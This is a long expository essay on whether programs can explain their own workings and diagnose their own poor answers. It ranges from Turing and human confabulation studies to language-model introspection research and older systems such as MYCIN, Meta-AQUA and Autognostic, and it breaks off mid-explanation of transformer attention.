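# Programs That Can Explain Their Own Workings and Diagnose Their Own Poor Answers

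## What this minimal kind of self-awareness asks of a program

A computer program is self-aware in a minimal sense if it can give useful information about its own operations and can find out, after a poor answer, why the answer was poor. This does not require feelings or consciousness. The idea is older than the name "artificial intelligence", and it has become an everyday matter now that people ask chat assistants what went wrong when an answer disappoints. An assistant will nearly always produce an explanation, but it is much less certain that the explanation has anything to do with the cause.

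Suppose a user attaches a long contract and asks an assistant what one clause requires her to do. The assistant replies with generalities, saying that contracts of this type set out the duties of both sides, that the exact wording matters, and that a lawyer could help. She asks why it did not address the clause. The failure could have several quite different causes. The software around the assistant may have cut the document off before the clause. The assistant may have had the whole text but missed her instruction. It may lack knowledge of the relevant branch of law. Its training may have made it too cautious about anything that resembles legal advice, or given it a habit of answering every question about a long document with an overview.

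All of these causes would put much the same paragraph on her screen, but they call for different remedies. If the document arrived incomplete, she should paste in the clause. If the assistant missed the instruction, she can repeat it on its own. If the assistant was too cautious, it may help to say that she wants the wording explained and will decide for herself whether to sign. If it lacks the knowledge, no rewording will supply it, and she should find the relevant law or ask someone who knows it. If the cause is a habit, asking it to quote the clause first may help, though a lasting fix has to come from the developer. A useful diagnosis helps her choose among these remedies, which an apology for being too general does not do, because it only describes the failure again. A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none, because she may spend an hour splitting up a file that had arrived intact.

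### Reporting and diagnosing

A *self-report* is any statement a program makes about its own states, habits or reasoning, whether true or not. A *self-diagnosis* is a self-report that gives a cause for a particular poor answer. Neither term implies success, so minimal self-awareness also requires that the report be useful and the diagnosis correct.

Whether information is useful depends on who is asking. A program that accurately reports its exact memory use will interest an engineer with a slow server but won't help the reader of the contract. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a related condition when it defines "policy-introspection" as a model's ability to form accurate and decision-relevant beliefs about its own policy, meaning how it responds to situations. In the contract case, the user makes the relevant decisions about what to resend, what to rephrase, and when to give up and go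 elsewhere.

A self-diagnosis is correct only if the cause it names made the answer worse. Saying that the truncated document caused the poor answer implies that the answer would have been better with the full document and everything else unchanged. The document may have been cut short, but that doesn't explain the answer if the assistant would have given the same overview after reading all of it.

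So a program could have one half of the capacity without the other. It might accurately report how many pages it received and which instructions it was following, but fail to identify which of these facts explained its poor answer. Or it might name the right cause only by luck, because it attributes every poor answer to truncated documents.

### A machine as its own subject matter

People have doubted that a machine can deal with itself since at least 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) listed things that people supposed no machine would ever do, such as falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, or being "the subject of its own thought". He granted that the last claim can be answered only by showing that the machine has some thought with some subject matter. But he argued that "the subject matter of a machine's operations" means something to the people who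 work with the machine. If a machine is solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0, the equation is part of its subject matter at that moment, and a machine can be its own subject matter in the same sense. It can help to write its own programs, predict the effects of changes to its structure, and use the results of its behaviour to revise its programs so that they serve some purpose better. Turing considered these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

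The reply moves the question from the machine's inner life to what its operations are about. It also contains a rough sketch of diagnosis, because a machine that changes its program based on its results has to connect some result with some part of the program.

In the same discussion, Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", where a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended, from "errors of conclusion", which arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output, as when the machine types a false sentence. Engineers have long built machines that detect faulty components. The contract case is harder because there may be no faulty component. An assistant with a bad habit runs exactly as its training shaped it, so a hardware check would find nothing wrong.

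Turing was answering, among others, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who argued in 1949 that no mechanism could feel "grief when its valves fuse", though it might "artificially signal" grief, which he thought an easy contrivance. Minimal self-awareness requires only the signal, but the program must correctly report which valve has fused and whether that fault spoiled the answer, which has not proved easy. Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question about machines. The same applies to the question of whether a program has this minimal self-awareness.

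Some philosophers would object that this leaves out something essential. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, reply to two such objections. The first is that a system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states, and that these require consciousness. The second, inspired by Kant, is that genuine mental states require the ability to judge "these are my thoughts", and hence the concepts of self and of thought. Kammerer and Frankish believe that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, is an illusion, but their main reply does not depend on that. They reply that even if the objectors are right about the word "mental", we can coin another word for states that play the same role without consciousness or a concept of self, and ask how a system might represent those. The inquiry would hardly change. This reply seems sufficient here,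 since a user who needs to know whether her document arrived whole does not need the program to have a concept of self.

### How people know their own minds, and how often they do not

Most of the vocabulary for self-knowledge comes from work on humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes introspection as a process by which we learn about our own current or very recent mental states, but adds that not every such process counts. For example, someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected. Philosophers disagree about what else introspection requires.

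Some philosophers hold that the mind monitors itself directly. David Armstrong compared this monitoring to perception, with an inner sense that scans the mind's other states, while David Rosenthal described it as having a higher-order belief about a state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) treats both views as versions of a strong notion, on which a system must have representations about its other representations. The paper illustrates the difference with reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Much apparent self-monitoring doesn't meet this standard. For example, a program could follow a simple rule to print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal quantity passed a threshold, and it might be right nearly every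 time without representing anything as a state of its own.

The rival theories hold that people know themselves much as they know others, by interpretation. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that we know our own attitudes by applying to ourselves the capacity we use to read other minds. In Alex Byrne's related view, people answer the question "do I believe this?" by considering whether the thing is true, without inspecting the belief itself.

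The best-known evidence for the interpretive view comes from psychology. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. People favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but no one mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost all said no.

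In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs before a free-association task. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the average rate of the answers they were meant to prompt, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, for example that Tide is the best-known brand or that their mother uses it.

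An older experiment by Norman Maier is perhaps closer to the kind of problem-solving people now give to programs. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord moving. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported that the hint had played a part, even under persistent questioning. Maier had also found that another cue, twirling a weight on a cord, helped no one. The people who saw this useless cue before the real one all credited the useless one.

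Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked why they did something report what would plausibly cause such behaviour, rather than consulting a memory of the process. Their strongest support is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Participants read a long job application in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then rated her and said how each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such details would influence a judgement. The two sets of accounts agreed closely, with correlations between .77 and .99 depending on the judgement. For intelligence, about which everyone has a sensible theory, participants' reports correlated .94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed,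 the participants' correlations were only −.31, .14 and .11, and the outsiders did about as badly.

*Confabulation* is the usual word for a plausible account of one's own reasoning that is not based on the process it describes. The intelligence ratings show that such an account can also be true. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a person's report counts only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the situation. They were looking for *privileged access*, information a system has about itself that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs lacks.

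Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, also discusses Ericsson and Simon, who modelled how people generate such reports and used the model to identify when the reports are reliable.

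*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong to fault the shoppers for missing a psychological cause of their decision, because introspection concerns the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the weave and wavered between two pairs without knowing that their position decided her choice. This may well defend introspection as philosophers understand it, but it helps little with self-diagnosis, where the user wants to know the cause.

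### What a language model is, and what it would take for one to introspect

Today's assistants are built on *language models*. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, trained to predict how a text continues. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Instructions, attachments and the model's own earlier words must all fit within a limit called the *context window*.

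The network's *activations*, or hidden states, are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They change with every text, whereas the adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training. Many current models also produce intermediate text before they answer. This text is called their *written reasoning*, or chain of thought, and the user may or may not see it. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and it is a likely source of the caution and habits in the contract case.

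Such a model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including people's accounts of how they wrote a poem or why they made a mistake, so it has a large supply of the plausible theories that Nisbett and Wilson described. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model described brainstorming, picturing the animals on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times while making adjustments. It could not read anything aloud, and this version did no drafting before it answered. On a charitable reading, parts of the story correspond to something in the model, since the choice of rhyme in the first lines did influence the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think imitation of human reports is by far the most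 likely explanation, and they do not count the description as introspection.

Their own definition is deliberately "lightweight". An introspective self-report must correctly describe an internal state or mechanism of the model, and a causal process must link that state or mechanism to the report. They drop the traditional requirement that introspection be immediate, and they do not require privileged access. To avoid implying consciousness, they say "internal" where philosophers would say "mental".

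Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The model cannot read this setting directly, and it cannot have learned it in training, because the user sets it for each conversation. Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having a temperature when asked directly. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At the low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, judged this plain and factual, and answered "low". At the high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes and quivering scents, and answered "high". The setting affects the style, the model reasons about the style, and that reasoning leads to the report. The judgements were not always right, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often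 they were, because they meant only to show what a qualifying report could look like.

This seems to resemble the woman and the mirror. Anyone who read the two sentences could have made the same judgement, so the model had no privileged access to its temperature. It seems better to keep the word *introspection* for self-reports that a system forms from its own internal states and not only from what an outside observer could also see. The temperature report is then a sound and useful inference from the model's own behaviour, but not introspection in this narrower sense. Whether language models ever have privileged access is an open question, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence as mixed.

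The elephant cases do show the difference between an accurate report and one that depends on the state it describes. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for such networks, because its training taught it to say so. The model has not inspected itself, and would presumably give the same answer if someone could change its architecture. Lindsey calls this dependence grounding and lists it as one of four criteria for introspection. When a report about a property is grounded, in the words of *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), "changing that property would change the report".

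A report can also depend on a state and still be inaccurate, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. In some ways this is the better fault, because one can correct for it. A true report that would have been the same in any case doesn't help with diagnosis, because it gives no information about the present occasion.

### Which account the minimal sense needs

This minimal kind of self-awareness does not need direct inner monitoring. If the threshold rule of Singh and colleagues went off when, and only when, something had disturbed the program's workings, a user could rely on it, regardless of what it failed to represent. Singh and colleagues direct their criticism at claims of a dedicated capacity for self-inspection, and they say the inferential view is easier to satisfy, so the minimal kind can use the inferential view.

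Something like Comșa and Shanahan's causal requirement seems necessary, and for self-diagnosis it has to cover two links: the report must depend on the state it describes, and that state must have produced the poor answer. Without the first link, the program is like the shoppers, though it could still be right fairly often. A model trained on text about language models may suggest that it overlooked an instruction in a long document because this is a common failing, just as participants explained their intelligence ratings well because they had a good theory. Such a suggestion is useful as a hypothesis, but it will mislead in unusual cases, which are the ones where the user most needs help.

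Privileged access, meaning access that no outsider shares, is best treated as an extra. A program that reports "I received only the first forty pages" may be relaying something the developer could read in a log, but the report still helps a user who cannot see the log. Privileged access becomes important when someone wants to rely on the program's reports instead of outside checks.

This leaves room for many designs, and Kammerer and Frankish offer a helpful way to compare them. They define introspection as any process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its ongoing behaviour, which is broad enough to include self-interpretation. Introspective devices can vary in how directly they are connected to what they represent. A mercury thermometer responds to the temperature itself, while the reading in a weather app depends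 on a long chain of intermediate steps. The devices can also vary in how conceptual their output is, from something like a sensation to something like a belief, and in how far the rest of the system can alter the way they work. A program that has to explain itself to a stranger must at some point produce conceptual output, since a user cannot learn which page is missing from an alarm that cannot be put into words. The program can use whatever degree of directness and flexibility works.

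Devices may also differ in which of their states they pick out, and these need not be the ones people notice in themselves. Kammerer and Frankish imagine a creature, the "controller", that knows its internal states only as capacities to do things in the world. Where a human would recall a PIN, the controller would register that it can withdraw money. An assistant would already be quite helpful if all it could reliably state was what it could do with the attached contract. Kammerer and Frankish also suggest that artificial systems, which are open to attack in ways that brains are not, may do well with several independent monitors on the same process. So we need not expect a program to have a single faculty of self-knowledge. It may detect one cause of failure reliably and only guess at another.

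When a user complains about a poor answer, the program has already produced it, so current introspection alone cannot explain what went wrong. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that you may know you were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but not by current introspection alone. The program has to use information that has survived from the time of the answer or reconstruct what happened. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, when a first-person account conflicts with the best model that outsiders can build from the evidence, cognitive scientists favor the outsiders' model. The same policy seems right for programs, since their makers can rerun them and inspect their internals.

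A program's makers can also decide in advance what information it keeps. Kammerer and Frankish point out that people cannot introspect when or how they came to hold a belief, while a personal computer easily keeps track of when its files changed. A program could keep similar records of its own reasoning and consult them when an answer turns out to be poor. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed roughly this.

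## Programs that keep and examine a record of their own reasoning

McCarthy worked on what he called logical AI, in which a program stores everything it knows as sentences in mathematical logic and reasons by deriving new sentences from old ones. Such a program needs no special mechanism for self-awareness, because it can store sentences about itself just as it stores sentences about the room it is in. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) treated a machine's consciousness of self as its having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. He added that no program yet had all of these kinds, though some had a few.

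McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, reviewed a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, who had concluded that AI researchers had no idea how to make a program aware of anything. McCarthy replied that a robot should be able to observe the state of its power supply, its own goals and intentions, and how it arrived at its current beliefs. It should keep a journal of physical and intellectual events so that it can look up what it believed and did earlier. It should also be able to answer "Why don't I believe P?" for any statement P.

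That question matters for diagnosis because a poor answer often results from something the program failed to conclude. If the assistant with the long contract had been a program of McCarthy's kind, its user could have asked why it did not believe the clause required thirty days' notice. The program could have searched its journal and reported that no sentence from the clause's page had entered its memory.

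It is hard for a program to establish that it does not know something. McCarthy uses the example of a telephone number. A robot that knows the number can usually establish this by straightforward deduction. To establish that it does not know the number, it must show that the number does not follow from its stored sentences. Since everything follows from a contradictory set of sentences, this amounts to showing that the set is consistent, and Gödel proved that a theory of this sort cannot establish its own consistency. McCarthy therefore settles for showing that the number does not follow if the robot's sentences are consistent, which is enough for the robot to look the number up.

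McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, a draft, turned to programs that run for a long time, where he expected self-awareness to be most useful. One of his formulas reads:

Knows(Machine, ∀s′ (LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

In words, the machine knows in the present situation s that whenever its battery is low, it will be aware of this. A companion formula puts "not" in front of the part beginning with ∀. The machine then knows that its battery could be low without its being aware of it, perhaps because a sensor is broken. With the first formula, the machine can treat the absence of a warning as evidence that it has enough charge, but with the second it can't, and so has a reason to check the battery another way. McCarthy saw little use for sentences like "I am aware that I am aware", but he expected sentences of the form "If X happens, I will be aware of Y" to be quite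 useful.

McCarthy also wished that SNARK, a theorem prover written by Mark Stickel, could observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. This would be a full self-diagnosis, since it would identify the cause and suggest a remedy. He sketched how a program might do something similar. In his sketch, a reasoning program runs a theorem prover as a subprogram and occasionally checks the intermediate results. If too many are redundant, it restarts the prover from different initial conditions and forbids it to generate sentences of a certain form. The supervising program needs only limited knowledge of how the prover works, but it must be able to read the intermediate results, and someone must have told it what counts as redundant.

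### How a program can read itself

A program that uses reflection obtains descriptions of its own values and acts on them, and it can do the same with its own code. Lisp, the programming language that McCarthy designed in the late 1950s, makes this easy because Lisp programs have the same form as Lisp data. The expression (+ 2 3) is both an instruction to add two numbers and a list of three items. Another part of the program can read the list and change the plus sign to a minus sign before running it. McCarthy thought that programs that examine themselves would probably need this feature, and that dropping it from later languages was a mistake.

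Many current languages offer other forms of reflection. A running Python program, for example, can look up which function is executing, which function called it, and what values its variables hold. Suppose a billing program is about to print a total of zero. It could inspect the list of items, find it empty, look up which function supplied the list, and warn the clerk that the order file had failed to load. This small piece of self-diagnosis works because a programmer foresaw that an empty list would be suspicious.

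Reflection of this sort mostly concerns the present moment. A function that has finished leaves nothing to inspect unless the program stored something while it ran. A *trace* is a stored record of the steps a program took to reach a result, and a program needs one to respond to complaints about an answer it has already given. Some languages produce traces automatically. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of programs that record their own processing, describes a language called Funk2. Funk2 stores computational events as a graph and assumes that each event caused the events that branch from it, so it can keep track of several processes running at once.

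### WHY and HOW in a medical program

The best-known program that used a trace to explain itself is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that applies a large collection of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Its rules were more detailed than the three invented ones here, but they worked in much the same way:

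- Rule 1: if the bacteria came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, they are probably causing an infection.
- Rule 2: if the bacteria are causing an infection and are rod-shaped, the treatment should cover family F.
- Rule 3: if the treatment should cover family F and the patient has no allergy to drug D, recommend drug D.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it would try rule 3, which required a conclusion about family F. That led it to rule 2, and then to rule 1. No rule supplied the origin of the sample, so the program asked the doctor.

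At this point, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN would display rule 1, the rule it was working on, and explain that the origin of the sample would help to establish whether the bacteria were causing an infection. A second WHY moved one step up the chain, to rule 2 and the choice of treatment. HOW moved down the chain. If the doctor asked how MYCIN had concluded that the bacteria were causing an infection, it would cite rule 1 and the doctor's statement that the sample was blood. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led there and reporting which condition had failed. It was answering a version of McCarthy's question "Why don't I believe P?" some twenty years before he wrote it down.

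MYCIN explained its advice by citing the rules it had used, whereas the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking survey had to guess what had influenced them. If an engineer changed one of those rules, MYCIN's advice and explanation would change together. Anyone with a copy of the trace could have given the same explanation, so MYCIN had no privileged access to its own reasoning.

William Swartout, then at MIT, pointed out in the early 1980s that a trace shows which rules the program applied but not why the rules are sound. Rule 1 is reasonable because bacteria in blood are less likely to be harmless residents than bacteria on skin. The specialist who supplied the rule knew this, but nobody put it in the program because the rule worked without it. If the doctor asks why a sterile site matters, the program can only repeat the rule.

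The omission is worse for diagnosis than for ordinary explanation. Suppose the needle picked up bacteria from the patient's skin on its way to the vein. Rule 1 then gives a wrong conclusion, but the trace shows it working as written. To identify the rule as a possible source of the error, the program would need a record that the rule assumes a clean sample. Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that generated the advice-giving program from a description of the medical facts and principles and recorded how it did so. It could then justify a step by citing the principle behind it. He tried this on a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis.

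Others used justifications to locate errors. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes a system that identified which items in the knowledge base were responsible for a failure. Like TEIRESIAS, an earlier program that helped specialists correct MYCIN's rules, it used the reasoning trace to focus its exchange with the user. The user still did part of the diagnosis, and later work left more of it to the program.

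### A program that explains its own misreadings

*Blame assignment* means working out which step, rule or piece of knowledge caused a failure. Cox (1996), in *Introspective Multistrategy Learning*, uses a lawn mower to show why this is difficult. The owner can see that a loose wheel is making the mower veer to one side, but if the mower makes a noise and cuts the grass badly, the owner has to infer the fault, which may even lie with the person pushing. A reasoning program has a longer chain of steps, and usually only its conclusions are visible. Cox therefore argued that the program must represent its reasoning explicitly, so that it has something to observe.

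This work produced Meta-AQUA, a program that reads simple stories and tries to explain why the characters act as they do. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, define a reasoning failure by comparing what the program expected with what happened. In a *contradiction*, the two conflict. In an *impasse*, the program tried to find an explanation and couldn't, while in a *surprise* it should have tried but didn't. In a *false expectation*, the expected event never happens, and in an *unexpected success*, the program succeeds where it expected to fail. Cox and Ram treat these as symptoms and list the possible causes separately, under the program's knowledge, goals, reasoning processes and input. In each category, the item the program needs may be missing or wrong, or the program may have the right one but fail to select it.

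One of the stories concerns Elvis, a lodger who has hidden marijuana in a vase. A police officer arrives with a dog, which sniffs the vase and barks at it. In Meta-AQUA's background knowledge, dogs bark when something threatens them, and only living things can be the target of barking. It has no information about police dogs. The program therefore treats the barking at the vase as an anomaly and generates the question of why it happened. The only explanation it can find is that the vase threatened the dog. It cannot confirm this, so it sets the question aside and reads on. After the officer arrests Elvis, the program reads that the dog barks at the vase if it detects the drug.

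Because the new explanation contradicts the old one, Meta-AQUA stops reading and passes the trace of its earlier reasoning to its learning component. The trace records what the program asked, which explanation it retrieved, and the basis for each decision. The program uses the type of failure and the last stage of the reasoning to look up a pattern in a library of abstract failure explanations. It then checks the pattern against the trace and tries another if that one doesn't fit. Here it finds a pattern for cases where a new situation prompts an old explanation that later turns out to be false. The same pattern would fit a program that had only read about people hitting things to hurt them and so concluded that a girl playing baseball wanted to hurt the ball.

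Meta-AQUA applies the pattern to the trace and identifies three faults as causes of the failure. The definition of barking is too narrow, the situation is new to the program, and the threat explanation came up in circumstances where it did not belong. Each pattern also lists *learning goals*, which are desired changes to the program's knowledge. Here, Meta-AQUA's goals are to reconcile its definition of barking with the barking it has just read about and to tell the two explanations apart in future.

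A planner then selects and orders repairs. The program first widens the definition of barking so that dogs can bark at any physical object. Next it generalises the new explanation from this dog and this vase to dogs and containers, and stores it. Finally it adjusts the conditions for retrieving each explanation, so that barking at a living thing suggests a threat and barking at a container suggests contraband. The definition has to change before the retrieval conditions because the conditions depend on it. When a dog in a later story barks at a refrigerator, Meta-AQUA predicts contraband before the story mentions any.

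The program does less well with a story in which a dog barks at a rug. A rug is neither alive nor a container, so the program retrieves neither explanation and reaches an impasse. It may never have had the right explanation, or it may have failed to retrieve one it had, and it cannot yet determine which. It first treats the explanation supplied by the story as new. When it stores that explanation, it finds the similar one from the vase story, so it changes the diagnosis from missing knowledge to poor indexing. It then merges the two explanations into a rule about hiding places.

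### What the Meta-AQUA experiments measured

Cox and Ram tested the program on 166 automatically generated stories in six runs. For each anomalous or interesting event, the program earned one point for asking a question, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. They compared the full program with two other versions. One made the same diagnoses but set no learning goals and applied the repairs in random order, and the other did not learn. They describe the fourth run, which had 24 stories, in the most detail.

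| Version | Average points per run | Correct answers, run 4 | Attempts to learn, run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, learning goals and planned repairs | 93.67 | 25 | 8 |
| Diagnosis and repairs in random order | 76.00 | 7 | 26 |
| No learning | 46.67 | 1 | 0 |

The full program scored highest in every run, but its lead over the random version ranged from 4 points (85 to 81) to 37 points (103 to 66). In run 4 it tried to learn less than a third as often as the random version, presumably because its repairs left it with fewer failures to explain.

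Cox and Ram's experiment measures the benefit of planning repairs after a diagnosis, but not the benefit of the diagnosis itself, because both learning versions assigned blame in the same way. It therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that introspection is necessary for effective learning. They leave a test without blame assignment to future research. They also report that making repairs in a bad order can be worse than not learning at all. This happened on one story in run 4, where the random version scored six points and the non-learning version scored seven, but the random version still scored higher over every full run.

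The conditions were also favorable, because the stories always eventually showed that the program had been wrong and supplied the correct explanation. The blame-assignment component covered only faults in the program's knowledge and in how it retrieved that knowledge, and left out the other causes on Cox and Ram's list. Cox and Ram also had not implemented the last step of their design, in which the program would check whether its repair had worked.

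### Diagnosis from a model of how the program should work

Autognostic, built by Eleni Stroulia and Ashok Goel, does include such a check. It assigns blame using a model of the program it monitors, whereas Meta-AQUA looks for a familiar kind of failure. The model breaks the program's overall task into subtasks and specifies each subtask's input and output and how the two should be related. Stroulia and Goel describe trials with a route planner, a design program and two robots in *Evaluating a PSM specification language in Adaptive Design*.

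In one simulated trial, a robot had to reach a box and fetch it. It got close and then began to oscillate in small steps. One part of its control program was pulling it towards the box, and another was pushing it away from all stationary objects, including the box. The model specified that each step should produce a movement significantly greater than zero, so Autognostic detected the failure. It traced the failure to the subtask that combines the two movements, and then to the subtasks that supply them. It considered replacing the combining step, but found an easier change. The model contained another version of obstacle avoidance, which avoids only objects the robot has classed as obstacles. Autognostic switched to that version and resumed the task, and the robot reached the box.

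Resuming or repeating the task after a single change is a good test of whether the change works, but weaker evidence about what caused the failure. The robot's designers had considered adding a random movement to shake it loose, which might also have worked. The fault lay in a conflict between two parts that each worked properly. Autognostic attributed the failure to the part for which it had a substitute, which is good enough for someone who wants the robot to move.

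Autognostic could also deal with complaints about answers that met all its specifications. The user supplied the answer she preferred, and the system looked for a change that would let the program produce it. Stroulia and Goel tested this on the route planner. They recorded its performance on 150 problems, trained it on 40 of them by supplying the shortest route whenever the planner had missed it, and ran all 150 again. The routes improved significantly in each of three trials, though some of the gain may have come from remembered routes, because the training problems were also among the test problems.

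The quality of the diagnosis depended heavily on the model. If the model described a subtask's correct output only vaguely, Autognostic might miss the error. If it treated a large part of the program as a single subtask, Autognostic could not locate the error within that part. Close monitoring was also slow, taking 3.44 seconds per robot step, compared with 0.08 seconds when Autognostic monitored only the robot's progress from outside. Stroulia and Goel therefore had Autognostic monitor from outside until the robot began to repeat itself, then had the robot perform the task again in "slow motion" with full monitoring. *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System*, by Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues, describes a related project in which an agent was given a model of itself so that it could determine whether a failure had arisen in planning or in execution, and where.

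A model of its own reasoning process helps a program less when the process is simple and the error lies in the program's knowledge. Jones and Goel (2008), in *Retrospective Self-Adaptation of an Agent's Domain Knowledge*, describe a program that plays FreeCiv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Before founding a city, the program predicts how productive the site will be from intermediate predictions about things such as food and population growth. After founding it, the program can observe the real values. If the overall prediction was wrong, the program checks the predictions that fed into it, then the ones that fed into those, and so on. It traces the error to a prediction that was wrong even though all its inputs were right. Jones and Goel sketch a proof that checking from the top down is the most efficient order, assuming that errors do not cancel out. The method requires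 every intermediate concept to correspond to something the program can eventually observe, which is easier to arrange in a game than in legal reasoning.

### Note, assess, guide

Michael Anderson and Don Perlis designed the *metacognitive loop* to be a component that engineers could attach to many different programs without working out in advance how each might fail. *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) describes a version in which the host program supplies its expectations, for example that a robot told to go to a certain place will arrive within ten seconds. The loop notes when an expectation fails, assesses what may have gone wrong, and guides the host towards a response, such as trying again, recalibrating a sensor, asking for help or giving up.

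To do this, it uses three prepared networks of general concepts, covering signs of trouble, kinds of failure and possible responses. When the robot is late, the loop marks the corresponding signs as true and calculates how probable each kind of failure is. It then estimates how likely each response is to repair the failure, weighs that against the resources the response requires, and selects the one with the highest expected benefit. It can therefore act sensibly without being sure of the cause. For example, if a broken sensor and a stuck wheel are about equally likely, and recalibration requires few resources, it can reasonably try recalibration first.

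Cox and colleagues call this a "knowledge light" approach, in contrast to Meta-AQUA's detailed explanations. The loop is more general than Meta-AQUA but its diagnoses are less detailed. It can identify a probable memory failure but not the particular index that needs changing. Some versions, including those for robot navigation, monitored only the host's behaviour and not its beliefs. An outside observer could have done the same, so these versions did not introspect in the sense used here. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that neither the loop nor Meta-AQUA has an explicit model of itself. Neither could answer a question about which kinds of task it is good at.

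### What the designers had to supply

We can't easily judge from the literature how well this approach works in general. Nolte and colleagues searched 16 databases and identified 36 architectures that record their own processing and later use the record. Most of the records are symbolic, made up of readable units such as "retrieve" or "goal", and only one architecture relies entirely on numerical data of the kind found in neural networks. Publications were most frequent in the 2010s. Only about a third of the named architectures build on earlier ones, and their designers use so many different terms that Nolte and colleagues had trouble searching for the work. The reviewers could extract no evaluation data from the reports on at least half of the architectures, and the field has no shared benchmark. The working examples show that a program can diagnose itself from a record of its processing,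 but we can't say which method does it best.

The working examples all relied on steps that people had made readable. When Meta-AQUA's trace recorded that the program had retrieved an explanation, the entry already had a meaning because Cox and Ram had written and named the retrieval step. Doctors could understand MYCIN's rules because other doctors had supplied them. A language model has no such trace, since nobody wrote or labelled its internal steps.

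The designers also decided in advance what could go wrong. Meta-AQUA had a library of failure patterns, the metacognitive loop had a network of failures, and Autognostic had a specification of what each subtask should produce. Cox and Ram state that blame assignment has no general solution, and a prepared list is a practical substitute for one. It works well for the failures on the list. If no pattern fits, Meta-AQUA reports an impasse, from which its designers can learn that the library is incomplete. An unforeseen failure that resembles a familiar one is riskier, because the program may find a pattern that fits the trace and repair something that was not broken.

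## What a language model can and cannot find out about its own processing

A language model also leaves an unlabelled record of its work, consisting of the text of the conversation and the numbers the network stored while processing it. The model can draw on these numbers when it explains its work, but nothing in its design ensures that it does.

### From the question to the reply

Suppose the woman with the contract asks, "Why did you answer that?" The software around the model builds one long text from the developer's standing instructions, whatever part of the contract came through, her first question, the assistant's overview and her new question, with markers showing who wrote each part. The model then predicts how this text continues, as it would with any other text.

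The network has a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token enters at the bottom as a list of numbers that represents little more than the token itself, and each layer adds information to the list. To work out what "that" refers to, the network uses *attention* to get information from earlier tokens. Each layer stores two sets of numbers for every token. The *keys* determine which earlier tokens are relevant to a later one, and the *values* hold the information that the later one receives. Engineers call this store the KV cache. It lets the model use results it computed while writing the overview, as well as the overview's words.

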